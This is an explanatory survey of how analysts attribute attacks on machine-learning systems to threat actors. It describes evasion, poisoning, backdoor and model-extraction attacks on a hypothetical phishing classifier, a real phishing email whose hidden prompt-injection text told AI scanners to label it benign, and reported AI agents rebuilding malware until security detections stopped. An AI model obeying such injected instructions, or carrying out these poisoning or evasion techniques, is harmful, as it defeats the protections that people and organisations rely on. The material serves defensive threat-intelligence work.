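# Attributing attacks on machine-learning systems to threat actors

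## What it means to attribute an attack on a learned model

In computer security, attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who carried out or ordered an attack. After a break-in, analysts compare the network addresses, malicious software, working habits and choice of victim with those of earlier cases. If enough of this matches, they may name a threat actor, meaning the person, group, company or state they hold responsible. Analysts developed this method for intrusions into computers and networks. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, and an attacker can target it without breaking into a computer. The attacker can fool the model with a crafted input, corrupt it through the data it learns from, or copy it through its public interface.

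How much of the older attribution method still applies to learned models depends on the attack. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional threat intelligence, the gathering and sharing of information about attackers, as a solid foundation that was not designed for AI-specific risks. When a phishing email slips past a filter, analysts can examine its servers and links as they would in any fraud. A doctored document that a company collected from the public web two years ago may have no identifiable sender. Someone who copies a model through its interface leaves a long record of requests, perhaps under a false name, and the copy ends up on a computer that the victim cannot see. The manipulated input alone may reveal very little about the attacker. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves that for linear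 models, which add up weighted features of the input, attackers with different knowledge, abilities or aims can produce exactly the same attack.

### The machine, the operator and the responsible party

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) explains that an investigator may attribute an attack to a machine, to the human operator at the keyboard, or to the party ultimately responsible, such as an employer, a gang or a government.

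Lin describes an invented case in which an intruder takes remote control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco, using a hijacked computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84. The intruder is George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the group's leader, Sergey, had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service. They did not discuss hacking, but the friend mentioned problems with some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco.

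Karen's machine is the easiest to find. Its address appears in the victim's records, and an internet provider can match the address to a subscriber if it still has the logs. To find the next link, investigators need access to Karen's computer, and the law on that access varies by country. Even a firm identification of the computer in Greece does not prove that George was using it, because somebody may have stolen his login. Lin compares this to a road death, where knowing whose car hit the pedestrian does not establish who was driving. Some traces, such as typing rhythm, can single out one individual, but without a database of known people to compare them with, they show only that the same individual carried out two intrusions.

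Identifying the party responsible for George's actions is a different kind of problem from identifying George. Lin finds a plausible case for blaming each of Greece, China, the crime group and Russia, and forensic work on the computers cannot show which is responsible. The answer depends on motive, orders and what states accept responsibility for, so it is partly a legal and political decision.

Investigators can reach one level without completing the one before it. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a long espionage campaign by a group it called APT1. Mandiant identified machines and profiled several hackers, but could not establish their real names with any certainty. It still stated with high confidence that the group belonged with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. How far an investigation needs to go depends on what the victim wants to do. Identifying the machine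 may be enough to block an attack, but a prosecution requires identifying a person, and sanctions against a government require evidence about who gave the orders.

Attribution presupposes an attacker, but when a learned model fails, it can be unclear whether there was one. Investigators have to rule out accidents in ordinary computing too. Lin gives the example of a spreadsheet that vanishes after a command from a supervisor's computer. The supervisor may have forgotten, may be lying, may have been tricked, or may have been impersonated. A learned model can also make mistakes in normal use, with nobody attacking it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. The attackers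 had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using mathematical optimisation.

Machine-learning researchers often use "attack attribution" to mean identifying the tools that produced an attack, which is narrower than identifying who was responsible. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested whether a classifier could identify the algorithm, model and settings used to produce a manipulated image. "Toolchain recovery" is a clearer name for that task. An attack tool that anyone can download does not identify a machine, an operator or a responsible party, although Dotter and colleagues hoped that knowing the tool could support a case against a particular group when combined with other evidence.

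### A trained model and a firm that depends on one

Many of these attacks target a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its developers collect a large set of labeled examples, such as emails marked "phishing" or "legitimate". During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are long lists of numbers, so that the model's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. During deployment, the model receives new, unlabeled emails and predicts a label for each. An investigator has to consider both stages, because interference with training can precede the harm by months. The trained parameters also contain no record of which examples produced which behavior.

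Suppose a mail-security firm filters email for other businesses. Its classifier scores each incoming message for how likely it is to be phishing. The firm blocks messages above a threshold and delivers the rest with the score written in the header, the block of technical information that most readers never open. Customers can also submit a message to an online interface and receive its score. Every week the firm retrains the classifier on recent mail, on reports from customers' staff who click "phishing" or "not phishing", and on sample emails from public websites. An attacker could exploit each of these channels.

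### Evasion

An evasion attack uses an input crafted to make a trained model handle it wrongly. Spam filters were among the first targets, and NIST dates the earliest demonstrations against them to 2004. In image recognition, the standard example is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a model to misclassify it.

Microsoft (2026) found an email equivalent in a phishing campaign about business loans, which from 9 February 2026 inserted an invisible character into the middle of words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter searching for that exact string would miss it. A learned classifier might miss it too, because such models first split text into familiar fragments, and the extra character may turn "funding" into "fun", an unfamiliar symbol and "ding". Microsoft's detection rule for these characters matched roughly 21,000 messages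 on the day before the campaign adopted the trick and more than 1.3 million the next day. Other layers of protection in Microsoft's own product still flagged over 99% of the messages.

Attackers also hide whole passages. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless text that the recipient could not see. If the filter is a language model, the hidden text can contain an instruction. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained hidden instructions for any language model reading it to classify the email as "benign". NIST classifies this technique as prompt injection, separately from evasion, but the purpose here was also to get past the filter.

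To evade the mail-security firm's filter, an attacker needs to know roughly what the classifier will accept. The attacker can submit successive drafts to the scoring interface and keep the changes that lower the score. NIST says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the firm's classifier, and refine the message against that, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. Some methods build the surrogate without querying the victim, so the firm sees nothing until the finished email arrives.

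### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning changes a model's later behaviour by corrupting the data it learns from or retrieves. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that advanced spammer groups tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking huge volumes of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. An attacker with enough accounts at the mail-security firm's customer companies could similarly use its report buttons to mark phishing emails as safe. The next weekly retraining would then shift the boundary between what the classifier blocks and what it lets through.

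Poisoning can also make a filter block too much. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The poisoned messages were spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and so classified legitimate mail as spam too.

A percentage may misrepresent the effort needed to poison a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on datasets that grew with the model from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text). An attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. The evidence may therefore be a few documents in an enormous collection.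 If the mail-security firm built its classifier on another company's language model, those documents might be in a dataset that the firm has never held.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and poisoning is a common way to install one. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes the usual form for text. The attacker puts a particular word or sentence into some of the training examples so that the model associates it with a label of the attacker's choice. The model then gives that label to anything containing the trigger and classifies everything else correctly. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) lists spam filtering and phishing detection among the applications at risk, and its experiments suggest that a trigger works better if it is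 rare in the original data.

An attacker targeting the mail-security firm might plant harmless sample emails on a public website, all containing the same odd invoice reference. Once the classifier has learned to associate the reference with legitimate mail, a phishing email that quotes it gets through. The firm's routine accuracy tests would not reveal the problem, because the test emails would not contain the reference. This type of backdoor requires control over both some of the training data and an input after deployment, a combination that NIST finds in no other class of attack. Investigators therefore have two events to examine, the planting of the sample emails and the later phishing attempt. Different people may be responsible for them, since whoever planted the trigger could sell it.

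### Model extraction

Model extraction means obtaining information about a model, such as its parameters or structure, that its owner keeps private. The usual method is to send the model many inputs, record the outputs and train a new model to imitate them. Covertly training on the outputs of another company's model without permission is illicit distillation, the form of extraction at issue in the distillation campaigns of 2026.

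The email-security vendor Proofpoint is a close real parallel to the fictional firm. Researchers collected the scores that its product wrote into email headers, trained a copycat of its spam model on them, and used the copycat to learn how to write messages that would score better. Some of the scores were exposed through bounce messages, because a customer's mail server could include the score when it returned an email sent to a non-existent address. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, arguing that the copied score was an interim one that did not block mail directly, that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a second engine which this method could not copy. NIST lists the case as a demonstration by researchers that led to no attack in the wild.

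The mail-security firm exposes scores in its headers and through its interface, so an attacker could copy its classifier by either route. The attacker could then use the copy as a surrogate for an evasion attack. The firm might see a burst of odd queries in March and a wave of successful phishing in June, and would have to work out whether the same people were responsible for both.

### What each attack leaves behind

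The table takes the mail-security firm as the victim.

| Attack | Must the attacker contact the firm? | When does the harm appear? | What is left to examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes, to deliver the email; preparation can happen offline | When the email reaches an inbox | The email, its headers and links, the sending servers, and any earlier test queries |
| Poisoning | Not always; planted samples can wait on a public website | After the next retraining | The corrupted training examples, any record of who supplied them, and the altered model |
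| Backdoor | Not always to plant it; yes to use it | When an email with the trigger arrives, perhaps months later | The poisoned examples, the altered model, and the email with the trigger |
| Model extraction | Yes, usually many times | Outside the firm, when someone uses or sells the copy | Query logs, account and payment records, and the copy itself if anyone finds it |

An attack can leave many traces without revealing who ran it. In the invisible-character campaign, Microsoft found about 150 sender domains built from a small set of financial words, a weekly pattern in which sending nearly stopped at weekends, and a single block of network addresses that accounted for about 92% of the volume in two measured weeks. But the block was part of the infrastructure of ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform that the sender was abusing. ActiveCampaign has many other customers, so the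 addresses alone could not identify the sender. Microsoft linked the messages to a longer-running campaign that the security company Fortra had already documented, but did not name an operator.

The party that gains from an attack may not be the one that carried it out. Bursztein describes "countless cases" in which attackers artificially boosted other people's legitimate content, either to cover their own tracks or to get Google to penalise innocent users. If a burst of false "not phishing" reports helped one sender's emails past the mail-security firm's filter, that sender would be an obvious suspect, but the attacker might have filed the reports to get that sender penalised.

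## How analysts link an intrusion to an actor

Attribution in ordinary computer security often ends with linked incidents but no named operator, as Microsoft's investigation of the invisible-character emails did. Analysts collect an incident's traces, group it with others that seem to have the same operator, and compare it with known actors. They then test rival explanations and state how confident they are. *‘Unpacking’ technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, an essay by policy scholars and industry experts on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, explains that this work produces clusters of malicious activity and rarely gives the police an address to visit. "APT41", for example, is a label for an attacker that analysts recognise from one incident to the next, and finding out who works for APT41 is a separate task.

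Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the work into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and build a profile of the attacker. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic. Forensic evidence may establish exactly how an intruder got in, but a motive is a hypothesis that investigators have to test against others. The work can also start outside the technical level, since political tension may lead an agency to look for an intrusion before any alarm has gone off. How far investigators go depends largely on the damage, because a company may decide that an intrusion that did no obvious harm is not worth an expensive investigation.

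### Traces, and what it costs to change them

An intruder who takes over a computer creates files, log entries and network traffic. Removing all these traces is almost impossible, partly because some records are elsewhere, for instance with an internet provider. Securelist sorts the useful traces into tools, infrastructure and procedures. Tools are the software the attackers use, especially malicious programs they wrote themselves. Infrastructure is the servers and domain names the tools communicate with. Procedures are what the attackers do once inside, down to the order in which they type commands. Large groups need repeatable procedures so that one operator can take over from another, and this makes the groups easier to recognise.

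Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* adds the choice of victim, what the intruder was looking for, and "identity artifacts" such as certificates, domain registrations, payment trails and nicknames. A nickname can lead analysts to a person. The journalist Brian Krebs followed the handle "Judische" through years of posts on crime forums and found the same person using the name "Waifu" on Telegram and Discord. That trail was part of the investigation that led to an arrest in Canada over the extortion of customers of the data-storage company Snowflake.

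The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, published a similar list in 2018 in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. Its indicators are tradecraft (an attacker's habitual behaviour), infrastructure, malware, intent, and information from outside sources such as security companies and the media. The guide ranks tradecraft as the most important because habits are harder to change than tools.

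The Pyramid of Pain, which the security analyst David Bianco introduced in 2013, applies the same reasoning to a wider range of clues, ranking them by how hard they are for an attacker to replace once defenders start looking for them. File hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, are at the bottom because changing one byte of the file produces a different hash. Network addresses and domain names come next, followed by the traces that tools leave on computers and networks, and then the tools themselves. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which are the attacker's goals, methods and working habits, are at the top. The clues near the bottom are typical indicators of compromise, which are observable traces that suggest an attack.

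The pyramid is mainly a guide to detection, and a clue that is hard to change can still be common to many attackers. Many of them persistently send malicious attachments, for example, so that habit does little to identify who sent a particular one. A detail that is easy to change can be very informative if the attacker forgets to change it. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) describes attribution as a mixture of replaceable technical indicators, mistakes, overlaps and luck. Careless operators leave behind folder names from the developer's computer or text in their own language, or reuse a server from an earlier attack.

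### From separate incidents to an activity cluster

An activity cluster is a set of incidents that analysts judge to share an operator they have not yet identified. To build one, many analysts use the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. The model describes an intrusion as an adversary using a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Analysts draw these four features as the corners of a diamond and use what they know about one to investigate the others.

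Suppose a ministry discovers an implant, a program that gives an outsider continuing access to a computer. The implant is the capability, the server it contacts is the infrastructure, the ministry is the victim, and the adversary is unknown. An analyst searches for other programs that contact the same server and finds a variant of the implant at a telephone company. The variant also contacts a second server, which somebody rented from the same reseller as the first and configured in the same unusual way. The analyst then finds that configuration on a third server, which no one has yet seen in an attack. The analyst now has two linked incidents and an address to watch, but still doesn't know who the adversary is.

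Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how one security company applies the model. A single indicator of compromise is not enough to attribute an attack, and even several may not be. Analysts start to gain confidence when incidents match on more than one corner of the diamond. Timing also affects the strength of a match. If two attacks use the same server at the same time, analysts usually infer that one party controls it, but if the attacks are a year apart, a hosting company may have rented the address to a new customer.

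Analysts can make grouping errors that later comparisons will not correct. Several attackers may be inside a prominent victim's network at once, and analysts may mistake their tools for those of a single operation. Attackers also steal tools from each other. Once a company publishes a report that assigns a tool to the wrong group, other analysts will compare new incidents with that report, and Securelist warns that the error can contaminate shared knowledge for years.

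### Comparing the cluster with known actors

When analysts compare a cluster with known actors, they consider the attackers' goals as well as their methods. Zeltser gives the example of Salt Typhoon, whose targets include telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks. These are useful to an intelligence service, so a crew that specialises in online shops would be a poor match. Victims can also suggest mixed motives. A US indictment of defendants tied to APT41 described some thefts that suited espionage and others that suited profit, which supported the view that the group pursued both.

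Payments can connect operations that look separate. The US Justice Department indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the intrusion at the Democratic National Committee. The indictment showed that the same servers appeared in several intrusions and that one pool of cryptocurrency had paid for servers and related domains. The officers had also used the same hosting for the intrusion and for "Guccifer 2.0" and "DCLeaks", the personas that distributed the stolen files. Prosecutors have legal powers to obtain payment records, but security companies often do not.

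Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats*, interviewed 15 practitioners between November 2023 and April 2024 about how they attribute such intrusions. An advanced persistent threat, or APT, is a well-resourced attacker who pursues a chosen target over a long period. The interviews revealed three layers of work:

- The first task is to decide whether the attack is an APT at all. One analyst checks how many other customers of the company's email gateway received the same message, because an email that reached a thousand organisations was probably not aimed at one of them.
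- If the attack does look targeted, analysts identify the TTPs and compare them with earlier incidents. This tells them what else to search for in the victim's network.
- Some investigations go on to name a country. Analysts then look for extra clues such as wording, time zones and reused custom tools. One participant described North Korean operators who worked from nine to nine, six days a week.

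Seven participants said that a victim's first concern is the extent of the intrusion, not who carried it out. Knowing the intruder's country can still change the immediate response. One analyst imagined defending a Ukrainian network against two groups, one Russian and one Chinese. The analyst would try to stop the Russian group first, expecting it to destroy the network and the Chinese group to stay and collect information.

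These layers are less tidy in published reports. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* treats attribution as a matter of degree, ranging from clusters based on observed behaviour to the identification of an actor. Companies also give different names to what may be the same group, which 13 of Saha's 15 participants complained about. These names are not always exact synonyms, because each company draws its clusters from the incidents it sees.

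### Testing rival explanations

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It contained a block of data that matched earlier malware from the Lazarus Group, which the US government links to North Korea. Initial analysis therefore pointed to North Korea, which also had an obvious quarrel with the host country.

The matching block was a false flag, evidence planted to make the attack look like another actor's work. It was a "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools insert into a Windows program to list the tool versions that built it. Kaspersky's researchers found that the header listed tools from the 1990s, but the program's code referred to a component from a later generation of those tools. The attackers had evidently copied the header from a Lazarus file without changing it to match their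 own program. The US later indicted six GRU officers for the attack.

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method for catching this kind of mistake. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and then asks of each piece of evidence whether it fits or contradicts each one. For Olympic Destroyer, a small matrix could look like this:

| Evidence | Lazarus, building malware normally | Another actor imitating Lazarus | Another actor, not imitating anyone |
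|---|---|---|---|
| The target was an event in South Korea | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The header matches a Lazarus file | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| The header does not match the code | Contradicts | Fits | Contradicts |

The target fits all three explanations, so it does not help an analyst choose between them, though it seemed suggestive at the time. The header match rules out only coincidence. From the first two rows alone, an analyst would still have had to take imitation seriously. The third row favours imitation, because the method gives most weight to evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. But the matrix does not identify the imitator, and it would need another column for the possibility that Lazarus forged its own header to appear framed.

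Controlled tests give limited support to the method. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave a probability task to intelligence analysts who had just been trained in the method and to untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The trained group was better at assessing which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers reduced the mean error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's answers so that the probabilities added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts. The task was not a cyber investigation, where the habit of listing deception as a hypothesis might matter more. Still, a completed matrix is better regarded as a record of the reasoning than as evidence that the conclusion is right.

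A false flag can be worthwhile even if it deceives specialists only briefly. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, suggests that the aim may be to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. The public usually lacks the sources beyond forensic evidence that intelligence services may have.

### How much a clue is worth

The matrix records only whether a clue fits. To say how strongly it favours one suspect, analysts need a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the clue if the suspect did it, divided by the probability of seeing it if somebody else did. The rule for updating a belief is

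posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds that the suspect was responsible, as judged before the analyst considers this clue, and may be based on the choice of victim. The posterior odds also take the clue into account.

Suppose a private implant appears in 50% of the suspect's operations and in 1% of comparable operations by others. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 1 = 50. If the analyst initially gave the suspect a 10% chance, finding the implant makes the posterior odds 1/9 × 50, or about 5.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%.

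The result is sensitive to the smaller figure. If the implant leaks and starts to appear in 5% of other actors' operations, the ratio drops to 10 and the probability to about 53%, even though the suspect's behaviour has not changed. The smaller figure also has to include operations in which another actor fakes the clue. In the Olympic Destroyer case, a Lazarus header would have been close to conclusive if nobody else could produce one, but anybody with a Lazarus file could copy it. Analysts therefore need to know how common a clue is among other attackers and how easily one of them could fake it, and they cannot learn either from the incident they are investigating.

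Analysts can multiply the ratios for several clues together only if the clues are independent, meaning that once you know who the attacker is, seeing one clue does not make the others more likely. The Cipher Brief gives an example of clues that are not independent. An intrusion takes place during Moscow business hours, involves a Russian network address, and comes from someone with a Cyrillic keyboard. Any of the many hackers in Russia could leave all three clues, with or without government support, and so could an outsider pretending to be Russian.

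Suppose the suspect is a particular Russian unit whose operations always show all three traces. Suppose also that 20% of operations by others come from different Russian hackers and always show all three, while the remaining 80% show none. Each clue has a ratio of 100 ÷ 20 = 5. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which would raise a 10% prior to about 93%. But the first clue already separates Russian hackers from everyone else, so the other two add no information. The correct combined ratio is 5, which raises the prior to about 36%.

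Reports from different companies can be correlated in the same way. If three companies name the same group, each may have examined its own evidence, or two of them may have relied on the first one's report. Their agreement is much weaker evidence in the second case.

### Likelihood and confidence

An analyst who puts the likelihood of an attribution at 85% still has to say how well supported that estimate is. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, and the directive gives a range for each verbal expression, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Under the directive, analysts should not combine a confidence level and a likelihood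 in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

The implant example shows why both likelihood and confidence are necessary. The calculation gives 85% whether the 1% figure comes from thousands of well-documented intrusions or from a few dozen reports that a company happened to publish. In the first case, the analyst could call the suspect's involvement very likely, with high confidence. In the second, the likelihood would be the same but the confidence would be low, since a few more reports could greatly change the ratio. Conversely, an analyst may be highly confident that the evidence divides evenly between two suspects.

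Sophos, a security company, publishes definitions of its confidence levels. High confidence requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps and assumptions, a low potential for deception, and some consideration of alternatives, but it does not mean certainty. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. By this standard, an early match between Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus did not justify high confidence, because it depended heavily on an artefact that the attackers could have forged.

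Organisations with access to much of the same material may reach different levels of confidence. In January 2017 the CIA, FBI and NSA all judged that the Russian government had aspired to help Donald Trump's election chances, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. ODNI's *Background to ‘Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections’* (2017), which accompanied the assessment, describes the analytic process and cyber attribution. Governments and companies don't all use the same scale, so readers have to check what a particular organisation means by "high".

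### How distinctive attackers' habits are

Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the reliability of TTP matching depends on how many groups do something that others do not, which researchers can measure. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) counted the groups in two public catalogues that had at least one behaviour recorded for no other group. The first, ATT&CK, is a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, tools and groups from the non-profit MITRE, which also runs a counterpart for AI systems called ATLAS. The second, Malpedia, is much larger and covers groups and malicious software but does not list techniques.

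| Type of evidence | Groups with a unique behaviour, ATT&CK (152 groups) | Groups with a unique behaviour, both catalogues (807 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 34% | No comparable figure |
| Software | 73% | 26% |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 32% | 15% |
| All three, with extra techniques taken from reports | 84% | 36% |

The behaviours that groups share are mostly easy and effective. Of the 152 groups in ATT&CK, 79 relied on a victim opening a malicious file, and 72 sent malicious attachments to specific people. Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from Windows, appeared in the records of 46 groups. Public example code existed for nine of the ten most widely exploited vulnerabilities. Finding any of these in a network does little to narrow down the suspects.

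Of the 807 groups, 64% had no unique recorded behaviour, but only 418 had any recorded behaviour at all. Among those 418, 291 (about 70%) had at least one unique behaviour. The 64% figure makes the method look worse than it is, because much of it reflects missing information about obscure groups rather than evidence that they behave alike.

Missing information can also make a clue seem stronger than it is. ATT&CK lists only APT28, a group that the US government attributes to the GRU, as having used network denial of service, which means flooding a target with traffic until it stops working. The attack is common, and other groups have almost certainly used it. An analyst who took the catalogue literally would assign it an enormous likelihood ratio in favour of APT28, although it is weak evidence. Some gaps come from the way people compile the catalogue. When Saha and colleagues searched the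 reports that ATT&CK cites, they found 470 technique identifiers in just 122 of them, while ATT&CK had linked 451 techniques to groups in total.

A combination of habits could identify a group even if each habit is common. On average, two groups in ATT&CK shared only 7% of the techniques that either of them used. But the overlap would also be low if reports had described different parts of what similar groups do. Requiring more habits for a match also makes it more likely that investigators will miss one and leave the attack unattributed.

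Practitioners disagree about whether TTPs are the best clues. Some of Saha's participants preferred them, and one said that searching for individual addresses and hashes produced too many alerts. Saha and colleagues also summarise a study by Van der Horst and colleagues, who interviewed 15 ransomware experts and examined 27 incident reports. Those experts used low-level indicators more often than TTPs for attribution because they considered TTPs too generic. The two positions are compatible if one concerns detection and the other attribution, since a technique that every ransomware group uses is well worth searching for in a network but does little to distinguish the groups.

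Software is more distinctive than technique, but attackers are writing less of their own. Several of Saha's participants described intruders who "live off the land", using programs already on the victim's computer, such as the Windows command tool PowerShell. Others rely on open-source tools. Even custom software may have several users. One participant said that a single company had developed malware for about ten Chinese groups, so analysts could suspect a Chinese group without knowing which one. Another had seen teams finish with a network and sell their access on criminal markets, so later activity there came from somebody else.

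IP addresses and domains can also mislead analysts. Twelve participants used them when trying to identify a country, but one considered them much less reliable than before, because attackers now rent short-lived machines from ordinary cloud providers or hide among legitimate services. One participant had also seen signs that a group was operating through infrastructure hijacked from another group. The interviews show that these problems occur, but the sample of 15 people, mostly from the United States and Europe, is too limited to show how often.

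None of this gives an overall accuracy rate for attribution. One would be hard to calculate because analysts seldom learn who was responsible, and the cases that end in an indictment are not a random sample. Successful false flags do not appear in the statistics, and Securelist suspects they are more common than the industry realises.

### When skill stops being a clue

Analysts have long used sophistication as an informal clue to who is behind an intrusion. Custom malware, previously unknown vulnerabilities and simultaneous operations against many victims required money and a skilled team, which suggested a state. This inference was never very secure, and *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on how analysts characterise threat actors, warned against treating sophistication as the main measure of an actor.

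AI has made sophistication much weaker evidence of who is behind an attack. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic's threat intelligence team concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable guide to who was behind an operation. The team based this on cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. Anthropic selected the most notable cases from its own platform, so they do not show how common such campaigns have become, but they do show that small actors can now run them. That is enough to raise the smaller figure in the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing a sophisticated attack if a small actor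 is responsible.

Anthropic describes a Russian espionage actor, which it calls GTG-20006, whose AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the detections stopped. This kind of rebuilding quickly makes hashes and other fixed file signatures less useful. It also makes tools easier to replace than their place near the top of the Pyramid of Pain implies. A distinctive piece of code can still link two incidents if it survives the rebuilding, but analysts can no longer assume that the attacker will keep it to save effort.

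Procedures may also become somewhat less useful for attribution. Anyone can download an attack framework such as PentAGI, which automates much of an attack, from reconnaissance to data theft, so two unrelated operators who use it could leave similar patterns of activity. The language of a phishing email is a weaker clue to the sender's background when a model wrote it, and activity at three in the morning is weaker evidence of the operator's time zone if an agent works while the operator sleeps.

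Automation is less able to hide an attacker's choice of victims, purpose and personal mistakes. Anthropic found its attribution of GTG-20006 consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's evidence includes a Russian-speaking operator with the handle "JackPoterz" and a persistent interest in Ukrainian officials and suppliers of military drones. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters had their own tools and working methods, but Anthropic judged from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. One affiliate ran an automated system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but exposed a server's address and several access tokens for Telegram bots.

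An attacker who uses a hosted model also leaves evidence with the company that hosts it. The human operator of GTG-20006 intervened mainly to edit the instruction files that directed the AI agents. A victim would see the resulting phishing emails and malware, while the hosting company could see how the operator had organised the work.

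## Ordinary intrusions into AI systems and the catalogues that record them

Attackers often reach AI systems by conventional means, such as a malicious download, a stolen access key or an employee's account. They leave behind files, network addresses and account records, so analysts can investigate them with almost the same methods they use for other intrusions.

### From a model file to a network address

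Hugging Face is a website where developers publish trained models for others to download. Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange illustrate indicators of compromise for AI with two malicious repositories that the security company ReversingLabs found on the site in early 2025. One, "ballr7", belonged to an account named "glockr1". Outsiders can see little more than an account's username and uploads, but Hugging Face may also have an email address and login records.

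The repository contained a model saved in the format of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Such a file is a compressed "pickle", which stores data as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can include running a program. The attacker had put malicious code at the start and compressed the file in an unusual way, which probably explains why Hugging Face's scanner missed it. The file was also broken just after the malicious code. ReversingLabs tested the effect of such a break by inserting one byte near the end of a harmless pickle that wrote a text file to disk. The scanner stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous functions, but loading the pickle still created the text file, because the computer follows the instructions in order until it reaches the broken one.

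ReversingLabs published two file hashes for ballr7, one for the PyTorch file and one for the pickle inside it. Any company can search its own computers for these hashes, and a match almost certainly means it has the same file. The search would miss an altered copy.

The malicious code opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's machine that lets the attacker type commands. The code therefore had to include the address of that machine, 107.173.7.141. An investigator can ask the hosting company who was renting the address at the time, just as they would if the code had arrived in a spreadsheet.

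A similar upload appeared in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as the language model Qwen2 but contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. The file opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The repository had 108 downloads in three days.

### Linking two files and linking two operators

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* notes that the name "ballr7" resembles the names of malicious models another security company had found earlier. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes those earlier models. The first, from an account called "baller423", connected to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network. After that model disappeared from Hugging Face, JFrog found the same code in "baller13",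 a model from an account called "star23", with only the destination address and port number changed.

The matching code shows that the two files are related, but it is weak evidence that one person uploaded both. Anyone could have downloaded the first file, changed the address and uploaded it again under a similar name.

A shared address is better evidence, because a reverse shell is useful only to someone who controls the machine at the other end. NSFOCUS's *AI Supply Chain Security* lists four addresses from an analysis of nine star23 models, including the KREONET address from baller423's file. An attacker who copied that file would have had good reason to replace the address, but someone who re-uploaded it out of curiosity or to test the site's scanner might have left it unchanged.

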